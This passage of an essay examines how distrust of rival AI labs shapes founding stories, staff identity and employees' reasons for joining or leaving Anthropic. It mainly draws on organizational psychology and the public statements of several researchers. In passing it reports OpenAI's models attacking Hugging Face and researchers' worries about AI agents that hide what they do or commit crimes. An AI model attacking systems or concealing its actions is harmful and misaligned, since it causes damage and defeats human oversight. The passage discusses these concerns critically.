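Distrust and disagreement can also reinforce each other. In the model, opinions converge because managers learn from what their colleagues tell them. A manager who suspects the chief executive of hiding something will discount what he says, so a disagreement they might have settled by talking stays unresolved. By 2020 Amodei and Altman distrusted each other so much that neither was likely to persuade the other about how fast to release GPT-3.

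So disagreement over strategy is enough to explain LeCun's departure and, if Sutskever's testimony is right, most of SSI's founding. It explains part of Anthropic's founding. It can explain Musk's departure from OpenAI if the disagreement includes who should be in charge, but his later accusations against OpenAI go well beyond strategy. It explains little about OpenAI's own founding, since most of the founders had never worked for Google and so had not left it over a disagreement. Klepper and Thompson did not claim that their theory explains every spin-off, and wrote that there is "surely no single motive" for them.

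Their case histories also share a weakness with the founding stories of AI labs, because both rely partly on the founders' own testimony. An entrepreneur whose company succeeded has reason to remember that his old boss rejected a good idea, while the boss may say the idea was bad at the time.

### A small and overlapping cast

Four famous labs are a poor sample. Musk and Sutskever each helped found two of them, and Amodei worked at one before starting another. Altman co-founded OpenAI, and Amodei, Musk and Sutskever all later came to distrust him. The accusations against OpenAI might therefore be good evidence about Altman, or about one unusually quarrelsome company, but weak evidence about AI labs in general. The accusations are also not independent, because the people making them discussed them with one another and read the same news stories.

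The four are also famous because they raised a lot of money. The table leaves out researchers who distrusted their employer but couldn't find investors, joined a regulator, or stayed and kept quiet. The comparison cases have the same problem, since LeCun and Murati were well known before they left. If moral founding stories help attract money or staff, looking only at successful labs will make such stories seem more common than they are.

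Historians of the car industry have avoided this problem by counting every firm. Klepper and Thompson report that 725 firms entered the American industry between 1895 and 1966, and that a fifth of them were spin-offs. They attribute nine of the 13 spin-offs that produced leading makes to disagreements inside the parent firm. A similar count for AI would have to include every senior departure from a frontier lab, with the reasons people gave at the time and what they did next.

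## How a founding story becomes part of employees' identity

Seven people founded Anthropic, and by November 2026 more than 5,000 worked there. Most staff at any large lab know the quarrel behind its founding only secondhand. The story can still influence them if they hear it often and come to feel it is partly about them.

Psychologists and sociologists have studied how founding stories become part of people's identity in colleges and ordinary companies. They published the main studies between 1970 and 2002, before any of today's AI labs existed, so the findings suggest how employees might come to identify with a lab's founding story but can't show that they have.

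### What makes people identify with an organization

In *Social identity theory and the organization* (1989), Ashforth and Mael argued that people identify with a group more strongly when it seems distinctive and prestigious, and when they are very aware of groups they don't belong to. A breakaway lab easily meets these conditions because its founders say it is unlike other labs, its work is famous, and its founding story is about a rival lab.

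People who identify with an organization tend to act in keeping with its identity, support it, and see both themselves and outsiders in stereotyped ways. Ashforth and Mael thought these effects strengthen the causes of identification. For example, an engineer who thinks of herself as an Anthropic person may pay more attention to how Anthropic differs from OpenAI, and so identify with Anthropic even more.

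In 1992 Mael and Ashforth tested parts of their theory of how people come to identify with organizations by surveying 297 alumni of an all-male religious college. They asked the men how strongly they agreed, for example, that criticism of the college felt like a personal insult. Those who thought the college distinctive and prestigious identified with it more strongly, as did those who had studied there longer. Competition with other colleges made no clear difference, so a lab may not need a rival to make its staff loyal. The survey can't separate cause from effect, however, since some alumni may have thought their college special because they were already loyal to it.

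### Who applies

According to Nolan, most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many were effective altruists. They were worried about AI before they joined, and many probably already believed that careful people should be building it. An Anthropic employee who accepts the founding argument may have applied because she already believed it, rather than learning it from her colleagues.

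A lab's culture has a better chance of surviving growth if the lab can persuade newcomers. If the culture comes mainly from hiring people who already agree with it, it will change as soon as the lab has to hire other people.

Applicants also have good reasons to join that are unrelated to the founding story. Only a few companies have enough chips to train the most capable models, so a researcher who wants to work on those models has to join one of these companies. The pay is also very high. At OpenAI in late 2023, base salaries typically started at $300,000, and staff received shares worth about $2 million over four years, according to Best of AI's summary of Business Insider reporting.

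When several labs offer interesting work and a lot of money, the founding story may affect which one a recruit chooses. It seems to have mattered to OpenAI's first recruits in 2015, when they complained that "do the right thing" was missing from DeepMind's counteroffers. It is much harder to tell whether the story brings people to frontier labs who would otherwise have worked outside them.

### How newcomers learn the story

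The sociologist Burton Clark studied the histories of three American liberal arts colleges, Antioch, Reed and Swarthmore, to find out how they became distinctive. In a 1970 book and a 1972 article, he concluded that each had an "organizational saga", a shared belief in the college's unique history and achievements that had become part of how its members saw themselves.

The three sagas began in different circumstances. Reed's founders intended it as a place for intellectual work, free of the athletics that dominated other colleges. Antioch was losing students and money when Arthur Morgan became its president. He had students spend half their time in jobs away from campus. Swarthmore was in less trouble, and its leaders improved it gradually by expanding a demanding honours programme.

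Clark found that a single leader could start a saga, but it didn't develop much unless powerful faculty members adopted it and stayed committed after the leader left. The college also needed a curriculum that expressed the saga in everyday work, students who made it part of their own culture, and outside believers who gave money and moral support. At Antioch, Morgan built support by recruiting trustees and teachers who agreed with him.

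Anthropic has close equivalents. Its safety tests remind staff daily of why the company says it exists, and the AI safety community long supplied it with recruits and goodwill, though some of those outside believers have turned against it. Its founders are still in charge, so nobody yet knows whether the saga would survive after they leave. OpenAI has already lost many of the people who cared most about its original plan, including those who left with Amodei.

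Clark chose colleges already known for being distinctive, which is an obvious weakness in his method. Other college presidents may have had ambitions as great as Morgan's and told equally good stories without any lasting effect.

A saga also feels more unusual to insiders than it is. Joanne Martin and colleagues called this the "uniqueness paradox" in 1983. Employees tell stories to show that their organization is like no other, but people at very different organizations tell almost the same ones. The researchers identified seven such stories, including one in which a junior employee catches a senior person breaking a rule. In IBM's version, a young security guard refused to let the chairman, Thomas Watson Jr., into a restricted area without the right badge, and Watson waited while someone fetched it. In Revlon's version, the company's head fired a receptionist who had stopped him from walking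 off with the sign-in sheet.

"The Uniqueness Paradox in Organizational Stories" (1983) describes seven types of story that employees tell as evidence that their organization is unique, even though people at other organizations tell them too. The breakaway founding story isn't one of the seven, but the paradox applies to it. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all told a story about an untrustworthy leader in the field and a few people who felt they had to act. An employee who hears only her own lab's version might take it as evidence that the lab is special. If she heard all three, she might decide that this is simply how people start AI labs. A common story can still be true, so she would have to check the facts of each one.

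Amodei used to give every new Anthropic employee a copy of *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, by Richard Rhodes, according to VandeHei's summary of Kevin Roose's account. This is the clearest example of a lab's founder teaching newcomers to think about AI in a particular way. Amodei has compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Szilard urged other physicists to keep their work secret, then drafted the letter from Einstein to President Roosevelt that led to the Manhattan Project, and later fought to restrain the use of the bomb.

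The comparison with the Manhattan Project contains most of the founding argument, which is that once scientists know a weapon is possible, somebody will build it, and if Nazi Germany might be first, responsible people have to build it instead. A new employee may find this more persuasive in a respected history like Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* than in a company presentation. But Rhodes also describes how little say the scientists had over the bomb once it existed, and a reader could reasonably conclude that they should never have built it.

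The gift is good evidence of what Amodei wanted new staff to think about, but weak evidence of what they concluded. Many had probably compared AI to nuclear weapons before they arrived, and some may never have read the book.

### Defining "us" against a rival

People also define themselves partly by who they are not. Elsbach and Bhattacharya (2001), in *Defining Who You Are By What You're Not*, studied this in attitudes to the National Rifle Association (NRA), the American gun-rights lobby. They ran focus groups at a university in Atlanta, then tested their ideas in a postal survey of the area, with 405 usable replies.

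They called what they found "disidentification", in which a person sees her identity as separate from the organization's and thinks of the organization as a rival or an enemy. One focus-group member said of the NRA, "I can't even comprehend what they're thinking."

People were more likely to reject the NRA if they thought its members all felt the same way about gun control, or if they had little personal experience of those members, according to *Negative perception of NRA, controversial organizations helps many maintain a positive identity* (2001), a summary of the study by INFORMS, which publishes the journal it appeared in.

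If the same is true at AI labs, hostility to a rival could increase as a lab grows. Anthropic's founders worked with Altman for years and based their judgement of him on that experience. Most of the thousands who joined later presumably never worked with him. They know him from news reports and from colleagues, including Amodei, who called OpenAI "mendacious" in a 2026 Slack post. Anthropic could test this by asking its staff what they think of OpenAI and comparing the answers of former OpenAI employees with everyone else's.

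AI researchers may be less hostile to rival labs than the NRA study suggests. Its respondents were members of the public, many of whom may have had no friends who owned guns. AI researchers often have friends at competing labs, go to the same conferences and move between employers, so they have more chances to learn that people at the other lab disagree with one another too.

Disliking a rival may not be enough to make someone work hard for a lab. *Us Versus Them*, a later survey by Bhattacharya and Elsbach of attitudes to the NRA, found that supporters and opponents both talked about the organization but only supporters took action. Some opponents in the 2001 study had said they were likely to boycott companies that supported the NRA or donate to groups on the other side, but people don't always do what they say they are likely to do. The later survey also found that identification was related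 to people's personal experiences, while disidentification was related to their values. An engineer might therefore reject OpenAI on principle but become loyal to Anthropic only after enjoying her work and her colleagues there.

Companies can use disidentification deliberately. In UC Davis' *Disassociation From Company Identity Can Foster Change*, Elsbach gives the example of Saturn, a car brand that set itself apart from the problems people associated with the big American carmakers, even though General Motors owned it. Anthropic's presentation of itself as the "healthy alternative" works in a similar way. Elsbach also argues that people need to disconnect from an old organization before they can connect to a new one. If she is right, employees who came to Anthropic from OpenAI may have especially needed to distance themselves from OpenAI.

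### How doubt becomes expensive

After several years at a lab, an employee has more to lose by doubting its founding story than she did when she joined. She may have turned down other jobs, worked through many weekends, and told her friends why the company matters. If she decides the company is no better than its rivals, she has to admit that much of this was a mistake. OpenAI gave its founding team more to lose in 2015 by asking each member to personally promise to ignore counteroffers.

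Shares also give an employee a financial reason not to argue that her lab should slow down or close, since either could make them worth less. Employees who leave can usually keep the shares they have already earned, but for a time people leaving OpenAI could not rely on this. Willison quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who saw the agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. It forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives or to reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

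Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms within days of Piper's report and said it had never taken anyone's vested shares, so he kept his. His refusal is much better evidence of what he believed than a statement of loyalty is of what someone with rising shares believes.

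The agreement also makes it harder for outsiders to interpret the silence of former staff. An employee who left OpenAI before May 2024 without criticizing it may have been content with the company or may have been protecting her savings.

Wealth can also make doubt easier. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares, according to Particle's *OpenAI Employees Sell $6.6 Billion in Shares in Pre-IPO Tender*. They averaged roughly $11 million each, and about 75 reached the $30 million limit. Someone with that much money can afford to resign over a principle. Shares probably discourage doubt most when they are valuable on paper but employees can't yet sell them.

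None of this shows that employees who believe in their lab are insincere. People often hold on to shares because they think the company is good, and someone with a financial interest in a belief may still be right.

### The OpenAI staff letter

On 20 November 2023, three days after Altman's dismissal, a letter began circulating in which OpenAI's staff demanded that the directors resign and threatened to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned.

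The journalist Kara Swisher reported early that day that 505 of 700 employees had signed the letter, and by the afternoon more than 700 of about 770 had, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). By the end of Monday the count was 747 of 770, or 97%, according to people with direct knowledge quoted in The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam Altman’s ousting* (2023). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that the Associated Press had obtained a copy but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee.

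The signatories wrote as people who identified strongly with the company. They accused the directors of having "undermined our mission and company", and several employees posted that "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Noam Brown, a research scientist who had signed, wrote that everyone at OpenAI was united and that this was "not a civil war".

But OpenAI's staff also had a lot of money at stake. They were about to sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that the sale was in its final stages when the board dismissed Altman. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, thought the deal was "as good as dead" unless he came back. She also understood that one of the venture-capital firms had helped to draft the letter.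 *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* (Heeter and Clark) reported that the sale went ahead when he returned.

The signatories risked little by threatening to leave. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had guaranteed a job to anyone who wanted to leave, according to Fortune (2023), and Marc Benioff of Salesforce offered to match OpenAI researchers' pay. Staff later told Business Insider that the threat was largely a bluff, because most of them did not want to work for Microsoft, Wccftech reported. Some doubted that Microsoft would match their pay, although it had verbally agreed to. The letter was therefore weak evidence of the staff's commitment, and resignations by people with no other job to go to would have been stronger evidence.

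Some employees also told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign. The pressure would have increased with every signature. Once 500 colleagues had threatened to leave, an employee with doubts could not save the company by staying, because it would collapse if they all left. If Altman returned, she would be one of the few who had not supported him, a group that in the end numbered only 23. So she had good reason to sign even if she thought the board was right. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who didn't sign, also said there had been pressure to do so. He agreed that the directors should resign but objected that the letter did not ask for an independent board to replace them.

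Money and peer pressure together could account for most of the signatures, but real loyalty probably explains why so many people were ready to sign within hours. It isn't clear, though, that this loyalty was to OpenAI's founding story. The founders had created the lab so that no large company would control AGI, and Sutskever and Brockman had later insisted that others must be able to remove whoever ran it. In 2023 the staff demanded that the board give up its attempt to remove the chief executive, and threatened to leave for Microsoft, one of the largest companies in the world.

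Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* concludes that the vast majority of employees preferred to work at something like a traditional start-up, where their shares would be worth millions. This fairly describes their choice but may be too harsh about their motives. The directors had barely explained the dismissal, and an employee who cared a great deal about safety could reasonably have thought that breaking up OpenAI would make things worse. She might have signed out of concern for the original mission, and her signature would have looked the same as that of a colleague thinking about the share sale.

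### Who stays and who moves

Staff turnover is less dramatic evidence than the letter, but it covers several labs and a longer period. In 2025 the venture-capital firm SignalFire used a database of public career histories to estimate two-year retention at 80% for Anthropic, 78% for Google DeepMind, 67% for OpenAI and 64% for Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to one in Anthropic's favour.

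The retention figures give little support to the idea that a breakaway founding story keeps people at a lab. DeepMind, which has no such story, retained staff almost as well as Anthropic and much better than OpenAI, which has one. At xAI, which had the most hostile founding story, all 11 of Musk's co-founders had reportedly left within three years.

The moves between labs fit the idea better, since engineers who had worked at OpenAI often chose the company whose founders had denounced it. But Anthropic was small and hiring fast, and such a company will gain many more people from its larger rivals than it loses to them. Its shares were also rising quickly in value, which attracts new staff and discourages existing staff from leaving early. Programmers also liked Claude and may have wanted to work on a product they already used. Career histories show where and when people moved, but don't give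 their reasons.

SignalFire's figures also describe Anthropic when it was much smaller than it is now and had not yet sold shares to the public.

### Anthropic's culture after 5,000 employees

Nolan reported that Anthropic sometimes struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew past 5,000 people. Her sources were three former employees and two others who know the company well. That is a small sample, and former employees may be more critical than those who stayed. But what they described is what one would expect if Anthropic's early culture depended heavily on who applied. Only a limited number of people worried about AI catastrophe before it was a common concern, and the company has needed to hire engineers, salespeople and lawyers from outside that group.

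The founding story seems to have stayed largely intact as the company grew. Several former employees told Nolan that the founders left because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. This is close to the founders' own version. Some added that personal conflicts between Altman and Amodei had played a part, so at least some staff also learned a less flattering version or worked it out for themselves. Knowing the story does not mean caring about it, since an employee who joined mainly for the shares could repeat it just as accurately.

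Staff surveys could test whether the founding story changes how employees see themselves. Anthropic could ask new employees Mael and Ashforth's questions about how strongly they identify with their organization, repeat the questions a few years later, and compare people who hold many shares with people who hold few. If the story does have this effect, employees' identification should rise after they join and should not depend mainly on the value of their shares.

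Employees can also turn against their own lab, because the founding story gives them a standard to judge it by. Jacob Coxon, who spoke at the protest outside Anthropic's headquarters, had quit his research job at the company because he thought it was being reckless. Amodei had judged OpenAI in much the same way before he left.

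## How staff reason from distrust of rivals to working on frontier AI

Most people who work at frontier labs never explain publicly why they took the job, and those who do are unusual. Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who had written about the dangers of AI for years before he joined Anthropic. Evan Hubinger leads its research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Jacob Coxon and Shaya Zarkesh wrote after they had quit. All four take the possibility of catastrophe seriously, while a colleague who sells Claude to banks may rarely think about it. Their arguments show how a thoughtful employee can go from distrusting rivals to building AI, or later decide to stop, but they are poor evidence of what most employees believe.

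### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Carlsmith had worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, since 2019. He left in the autumn of 2025 to help Anthropic write its instructions for Claude's character and conduct. He explained the decision at length in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), where he conceded a great deal to Anthropic's critics.

He thought AI had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself might well be the cause. He believed that no developer had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world would forbid all of them from trying. In his view, the only acceptable reason to try was that someone else might build it anyway, and economic growth and cures for diseases did not justify the risk.

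Carlsmith supports a coordinated, enforced halt until people understand the technology much better, but he does not think this means Anthropic should shut down by itself. He argues that even if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, a policy of doing what you want every lab to do works only if the other developers reason in a similar way, and some of them seem determined to continue whatever anyone else does.

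He then weighed the harm of a faster race and the danger from Anthropic's own models against the good that a frontier lab is unusually well placed to do, such as studying the most capable models, publishing evidence of alarming behaviour and supporting regulation. He thought Anthropic was more likely than most to do these things, and he felt worse about the future when he imagined the world without it. He was not very confident in this. He acknowledged that without Anthropic its staff would be doing other, perhaps more useful, work, and that Anthropic might not do the right thing if that would cripple its business.

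Finally, Carlsmith separated the question of whether Anthropic should exist from whether he should work there. A new employee normally adds to whatever the institution is already doing, so joining a harmful one does harm, but a particular job can reduce that harm instead. He knew safety researchers at companies he considered worse than Anthropic, and thought they were right to work there.

This distinction is sensible but easy to abuse, because almost any employee can tell herself that her presence makes the company better. That claim is more convincing from someone who will shape how a model behaves than from someone who will make it cheaper to run. Even so, Carlsmith acknowledged an objection to his own job, which is that writing better instructions for an AI won't help much if the main danger is that it disobeys them.

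Distrust of rivals plays little part in his reasoning. He felt more comfortable at Anthropic than he would have at some of its competitors because he preferred its attitude to safety, but he did not base his argument on doubts about Altman's honesty or the founders' quarrel with OpenAI.

He also prepared in case the job changed his mind for bad reasons. Anthropic agreed that he could publish without its approval on anything except his work there. He planned to keep talking to people with other views and to keep enough money to be able to leave. If he decided that joining had been a mistake, he planned to say so and resign.

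It is less clear what would count as a mistake. Carlsmith thought there might come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone, and he wished he were more confident that it would. A reader of the LessWrong copy of his essay asked what conditions would justify dropping out, and quoted Holden Karnofsky's answer to a similar question. Speaking only for himself, Karnofsky had said he would stop if a very dangerous AI showed clear signs of meaning harm. In uncertain cases, he would consider what a pause could accomplish, especially whether other companies and governments would respond. He could not name in advance a test result that would settle the question. That may be realistic, but if the decision depends on a political judgement made at the time, people inside a lab can keep postponing it.

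### Coxon's reasons for leaving

Coxon trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation in a series of posts on X. He wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

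This is a fair summary of the founding argument, though Coxon was leaving because of it. He replied that hurrying to make superintelligence safe would require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available", and he thought there were some. He did not claim that the other labs could be trusted. He thought the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models had made an agreement between American labs more achievable, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He urged researchers not to treat "it's happening anyway" as a reason to put their heads down.

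Carlsmith also wants coordinated restraint, so the two men disagree less about the danger than about what to do before such restraint is agreed. Carlsmith thinks a careful person can do good inside a lab until then, but Coxon thinks people who accept the race as inevitable help make it inevitable.

Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares vested. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post that defends him, reports that some critics put his time there at six weeks. Giving up the shares makes his alarm more believable, although he kept his stake in OpenAI. But even four months is a short time to judge a company's culture.

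He also told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, though he worried that the pressure would make it skip steps later. He is therefore accusing Anthropic of irresponsibility for joining the race at all, and he doesn't allege that it broke any rules. He did say that Anthropic had "maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", and that this could help to justify pushing ahead.

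More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders publicly agreed with them. Coxon got a good deal of attention by leaving frontier AI, though people probably listened because he had worked on it.

Amodei told CNN a few days later that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". paddo points out that they agreed about the danger but not the remedy, since Amodei had just published an essay saying that slowing down did not mean halting training. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026), a critic of the labs, reports that Amodei also claimed in the interview that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed the claim almost immediately. Amodei's reading was hard to defend, because Coxon's first post had named Anthropic and accused it of gambling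 with people's lives.

### Hubinger's reasons for staying

Hubinger answered Coxon in public while still working at Anthropic. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, quotes the reply and notes that Hubinger had been giving similar warnings since at least 2022. (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

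The reply contains no argument for staying, but some of Hubinger's other writing suggests one. On his Effective Altruism Forum profile, he calls Anthropic "very good" and warns readers that he works there. He also rejects a comparison between Anthropic and another case by appealing to the "explicitly altruistic intent" of Anthropic's founders. This uses the founding story more directly than Carlsmith's essay does. It is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks the founders only wanted money, but it doesn't provide the plan that Hubinger says is missing.

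In November 2025 Hubinger published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), an essay he had first written for colleagues. He argued that most current models are fairly well aligned, but said he remained very worried about future ones. He thanked two of Anthropic's co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah, for discussing it with him. Someone who thinks the hardest part of the problem is still to come has a reason to work where he can study the newest models. Hubinger could also, evidently, tell the founders that they had not solved it.

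His colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, argued more generally that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns*). The commercial pressure would remain even if every competitor became responsible.

### Zarkesh on staying ahead

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and later led a team that built tools for its researchers. He left in the late summer of 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) says he joined because he believed in the company's founding premise that AGI should be developed by people who understood its risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. He still considers the premise sincere and thinks Amodei cares deeply about the world.

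Zarkesh objects to what people do with the premise that their lab is more likely than its competitors to do good. If they believe this, keeping the lab ahead looks altruistic. Compromises on safety become easier to justify if they help the lab keep its position, and any decision that might make it fall behind needs a very strong justification. Zarkesh thinks this explains how Anthropic changed. In his account, the company was at first unsure whether to do research on making models more capable, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and finally came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He also cites its decision to drop the promise to stop training.

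Zarkesh argues that Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. If it came to think better of its competitors, he says, it would have more trouble defending its own speed as a safety measure, so it has an incentive to think badly of them, especially of Altman. He argues that individual employees have this incentive too, because people who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful, and a good opinion of OpenAI makes that possibility harder to dismiss. Zarkesh says he didn't appreciate how much this had affected his own reasoning until he left.

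His main example is OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text. Labs guard these numbers closely because they reveal how fast research is going. OpenAI published them without any assurance that others would do the same, which Zarkesh calls "a true olive branch". As Zarkesh was finishing his letter, Amodei published a 4,033-word essay on controlling the pace of AI development that gave OpenAI's disclosure one approving sentence, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026). Zarkesh thought this dismissive. He argued that a lab can't easily lead by example once it has alienated the people it wants to influence, according to another Chinese outlet, IT之家 (2026). He urged Amodei and Altman to spend more time talking to each other.

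He gives Anthropic credit for its alignment research, its work on regulation and recent sacrifices such as delaying its next big training run. He also thinks a strong competitive position has real value. But he believes Anthropic has sped up the race by pushing the frontier and pressuring OpenAI and Google, and that its hostility to competitors and to China has made cooperation harder.

The four can be compared on each part of the founding argument:

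| Claim | Carlsmith | Coxon | Hubinger | Zarkesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone will build powerful AI anyway | Accepts, unless there is a coordinated halt | Doubts; thinks labs can agree to slow down | Doesn't say | Doubts that it would have come as fast without Anthropic |
| It matters greatly who builds it | Accepts, though a careful builder could still cause a catastrophe | Doubts that any private company should decide to | Accepts that intentions matter, but nobody has a plan | Accepts |
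| The rival is not trustworthy | Accepts mildly, for some rivals | Accepts in part, but finds the fear of OpenAI sometimes excessive | Doesn't say | Doubts; thinks Anthropic is too pessimistic |
| We are trustworthy | More than some rivals, but not enough | Rejects | Accepts the good intentions, not the ability to succeed | Doubts |
| Only a frontier lab has real influence | Doubts "only", but thinks it helps | Rejects | Doesn't say | Accepts that it helps, but thinks distrust wastes it |
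| Part played by the founding story | Very little | It is what he objects to | Evidence of good intentions | It drew him in, and he came to distrust its effects |

Even the two who chose to work at Anthropic don't claim it can be relied on to build superintelligence safely. They think it may be the best lab available and may still help kill everyone. This claim is much weaker than the one in a typical founding story, and an employee can hold it without believing anything in particular about Altman.

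### Staff at other labs

Essays as thorough as Carlsmith's seem to be rare at the other labs. The closest example at OpenAI may come from Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026 to become OpenAI's head of preparedness. VKTR's *a world in peril why mrinank sharma walked away from anthropic* quotes him warning of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and adding that there was a lot to do and little time. He didn't compare the two companies. Someone with his concerns might choose to work wherever the most safety work remained to be done, which could be at a less careful lab.

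Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has defended building stronger models by arguing that people will need them to make later models safe. Nolan reports that he also favours voluntary slowdowns and binding rules. His argument for building stronger models would apply equally to Google or xAI, because it doesn't depend on OpenAI being better than anyone else. The nearest equivalent at xAI is the warning about monopoly that Kyle Kosic gave at its launch, before he returned to OpenAI.

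At the end of September 2026, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Herbst reports that Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Vishal Maini said that when he joined DeepMind, it did not allow anyone to mention the possibility of extinction to outsiders. Victoria Krakovna and Neel Nanda, two researchers at DeepMind, worried about AI agents that hide what they are doing or commit crimes.

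Palisade, an advocacy group, has said it agrees that the companies are "gambling with our lives", and it was still looking for a sceptic willing to be interviewed. Twelve people who agreed to talk to such a group about extinction can't show how common their views are. But their example shows that people can believe the danger is extreme and have worked, or still work, at a lab that wasn't founded as a breakaway from another, so distrust of a rival is clearly not the only thing that leads such people to work on frontier AI.

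Herbst claims that researchers increasingly fear the AI itself. To support this, he compared how six people in AI talked before and after the summer of 2026, using language models to label 3,707 short passages. Four researchers called AI "they" about 40% of the time in earlier interviews and about 70% of the time in September. Pronouns are weak evidence that people's fears have changed, as Herbst partly concedes, because Palisade had asked the researchers directly about extinction.

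Employees of competing labs can also side with each other. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI wrote an open letter supporting Anthropic. In the passage Reece (2026) quotes, they argued that the government was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and that this worked only while none of them knew where the others stood. Zarkesh made much the same point about the labs' fear of one another nine months later.

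### Is it motivated reasoning?

If Zarkesh is right, we should expect Anthropic's staff to underrate their competitors' good conduct in particular, because their own work looks justified only if the competitors are bad. His accusation is more specific than the common claim that employees believe whatever their salary depends on, and it is easier to test.

His own change of mind doesn't prove it. When he left, he lost a motive to think badly of OpenAI, but he also had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media, and either could have changed his opinion. He already had doubts before he left, and someone who has given up a good job has reasons to want to believe he was right.

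Amodei's single sentence about the perplexity figures is also weak evidence. It was praise, and Zarkesh himself cautions that perplexity is only a rough guide to how much harm a model could do, and that OpenAI may expect to benefit from a slowdown based on it. Amodei might have been brief for these reasons. Still, a trusting reader would probably have said more about a rival that had just given away valuable secrets.

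An experiment would be more informative. Anthropic could describe a safety measure to its staff, tell some that Anthropic had taken it and others that OpenAI had, and ask how much it reduced the danger. Staff could reasonably trust a promise less if it came from people who had broken promises, so the experiment should use measures that anyone can check, such as publishing test results. If employees still rated the measure much lower when told that OpenAI had taken it, that would support Zarkesh.

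Staff could also write down predictions, such as whether OpenAI will keep a commitment for a year. If they were regularly too pessimistic about OpenAI but not about companies that Anthropic has no need to distrust, their judgement would probably be biased. They could also say in advance what OpenAI would have to do to earn more of their trust, because people who can't name anything that would change their minds have stopped responding to evidence. OpenAI's founders dismissed even DeepMind's safety initiatives as manoeuvres.

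Anthropic's defenders can reasonably point out that Amodei's written objections to OpenAI are older than Anthropic. Zarkesh accepts that the distrust has historical causes, according to IT之家. But this is a better defence of the founders than of the thousands of employees who never worked with Altman. Amodei also trusts Demis Hassabis, which would be odd if Anthropic needed all its rivals to look bad, though Amodei isn't a neutral judge of Google.

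Staff can also argue for Anthropic without mentioning its rivals' motives. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long critique that calls the strategy "deeply flawed", still lists several points in its favour, including that commercial success helps a lab influence policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Carlsmith's case for joining also depends mainly on what Anthropic can do. If such arguments are sound, it doesn't matter that some employees reached the same conclusion through wishful thinking. But an employee who relies on Anthropic's influence should want its rivals to listen, so she has particular reason to worry about Zarkesh's complaint that Anthropic has alienated them.

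Hubinger's warnings about extinction show that he is not telling himself comforting stories about the technology, but they are weak evidence that he judges his own lab fairly. Believing that AI is extremely dangerous can make it seem more urgent for the right people to lead its development, so the belief fits easily with a flattering view of one's own lab.

Shares and friendships could distort staff's judgement even if none of them disliked OpenAI. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of Carlsmith's essay, one reader argued that anyone who assesses Claude's safety should not stand to lose a fortune by finding it unsafe. An Anthropic employee replied that he almost never thought about his shares when arguing for something that would cost the company money. He was more worried about the influence of his social circle, his secure and prestigious job and his wish not to hurt people's feelings.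 Another reader answered that people don't notice everything that influences them. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, but said the shares were worth too much to turn down casually, given what he could donate and his own security and family. He decided to accept them for now and keep thinking about it.

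## Whether distrust of a rival justifies starting another lab

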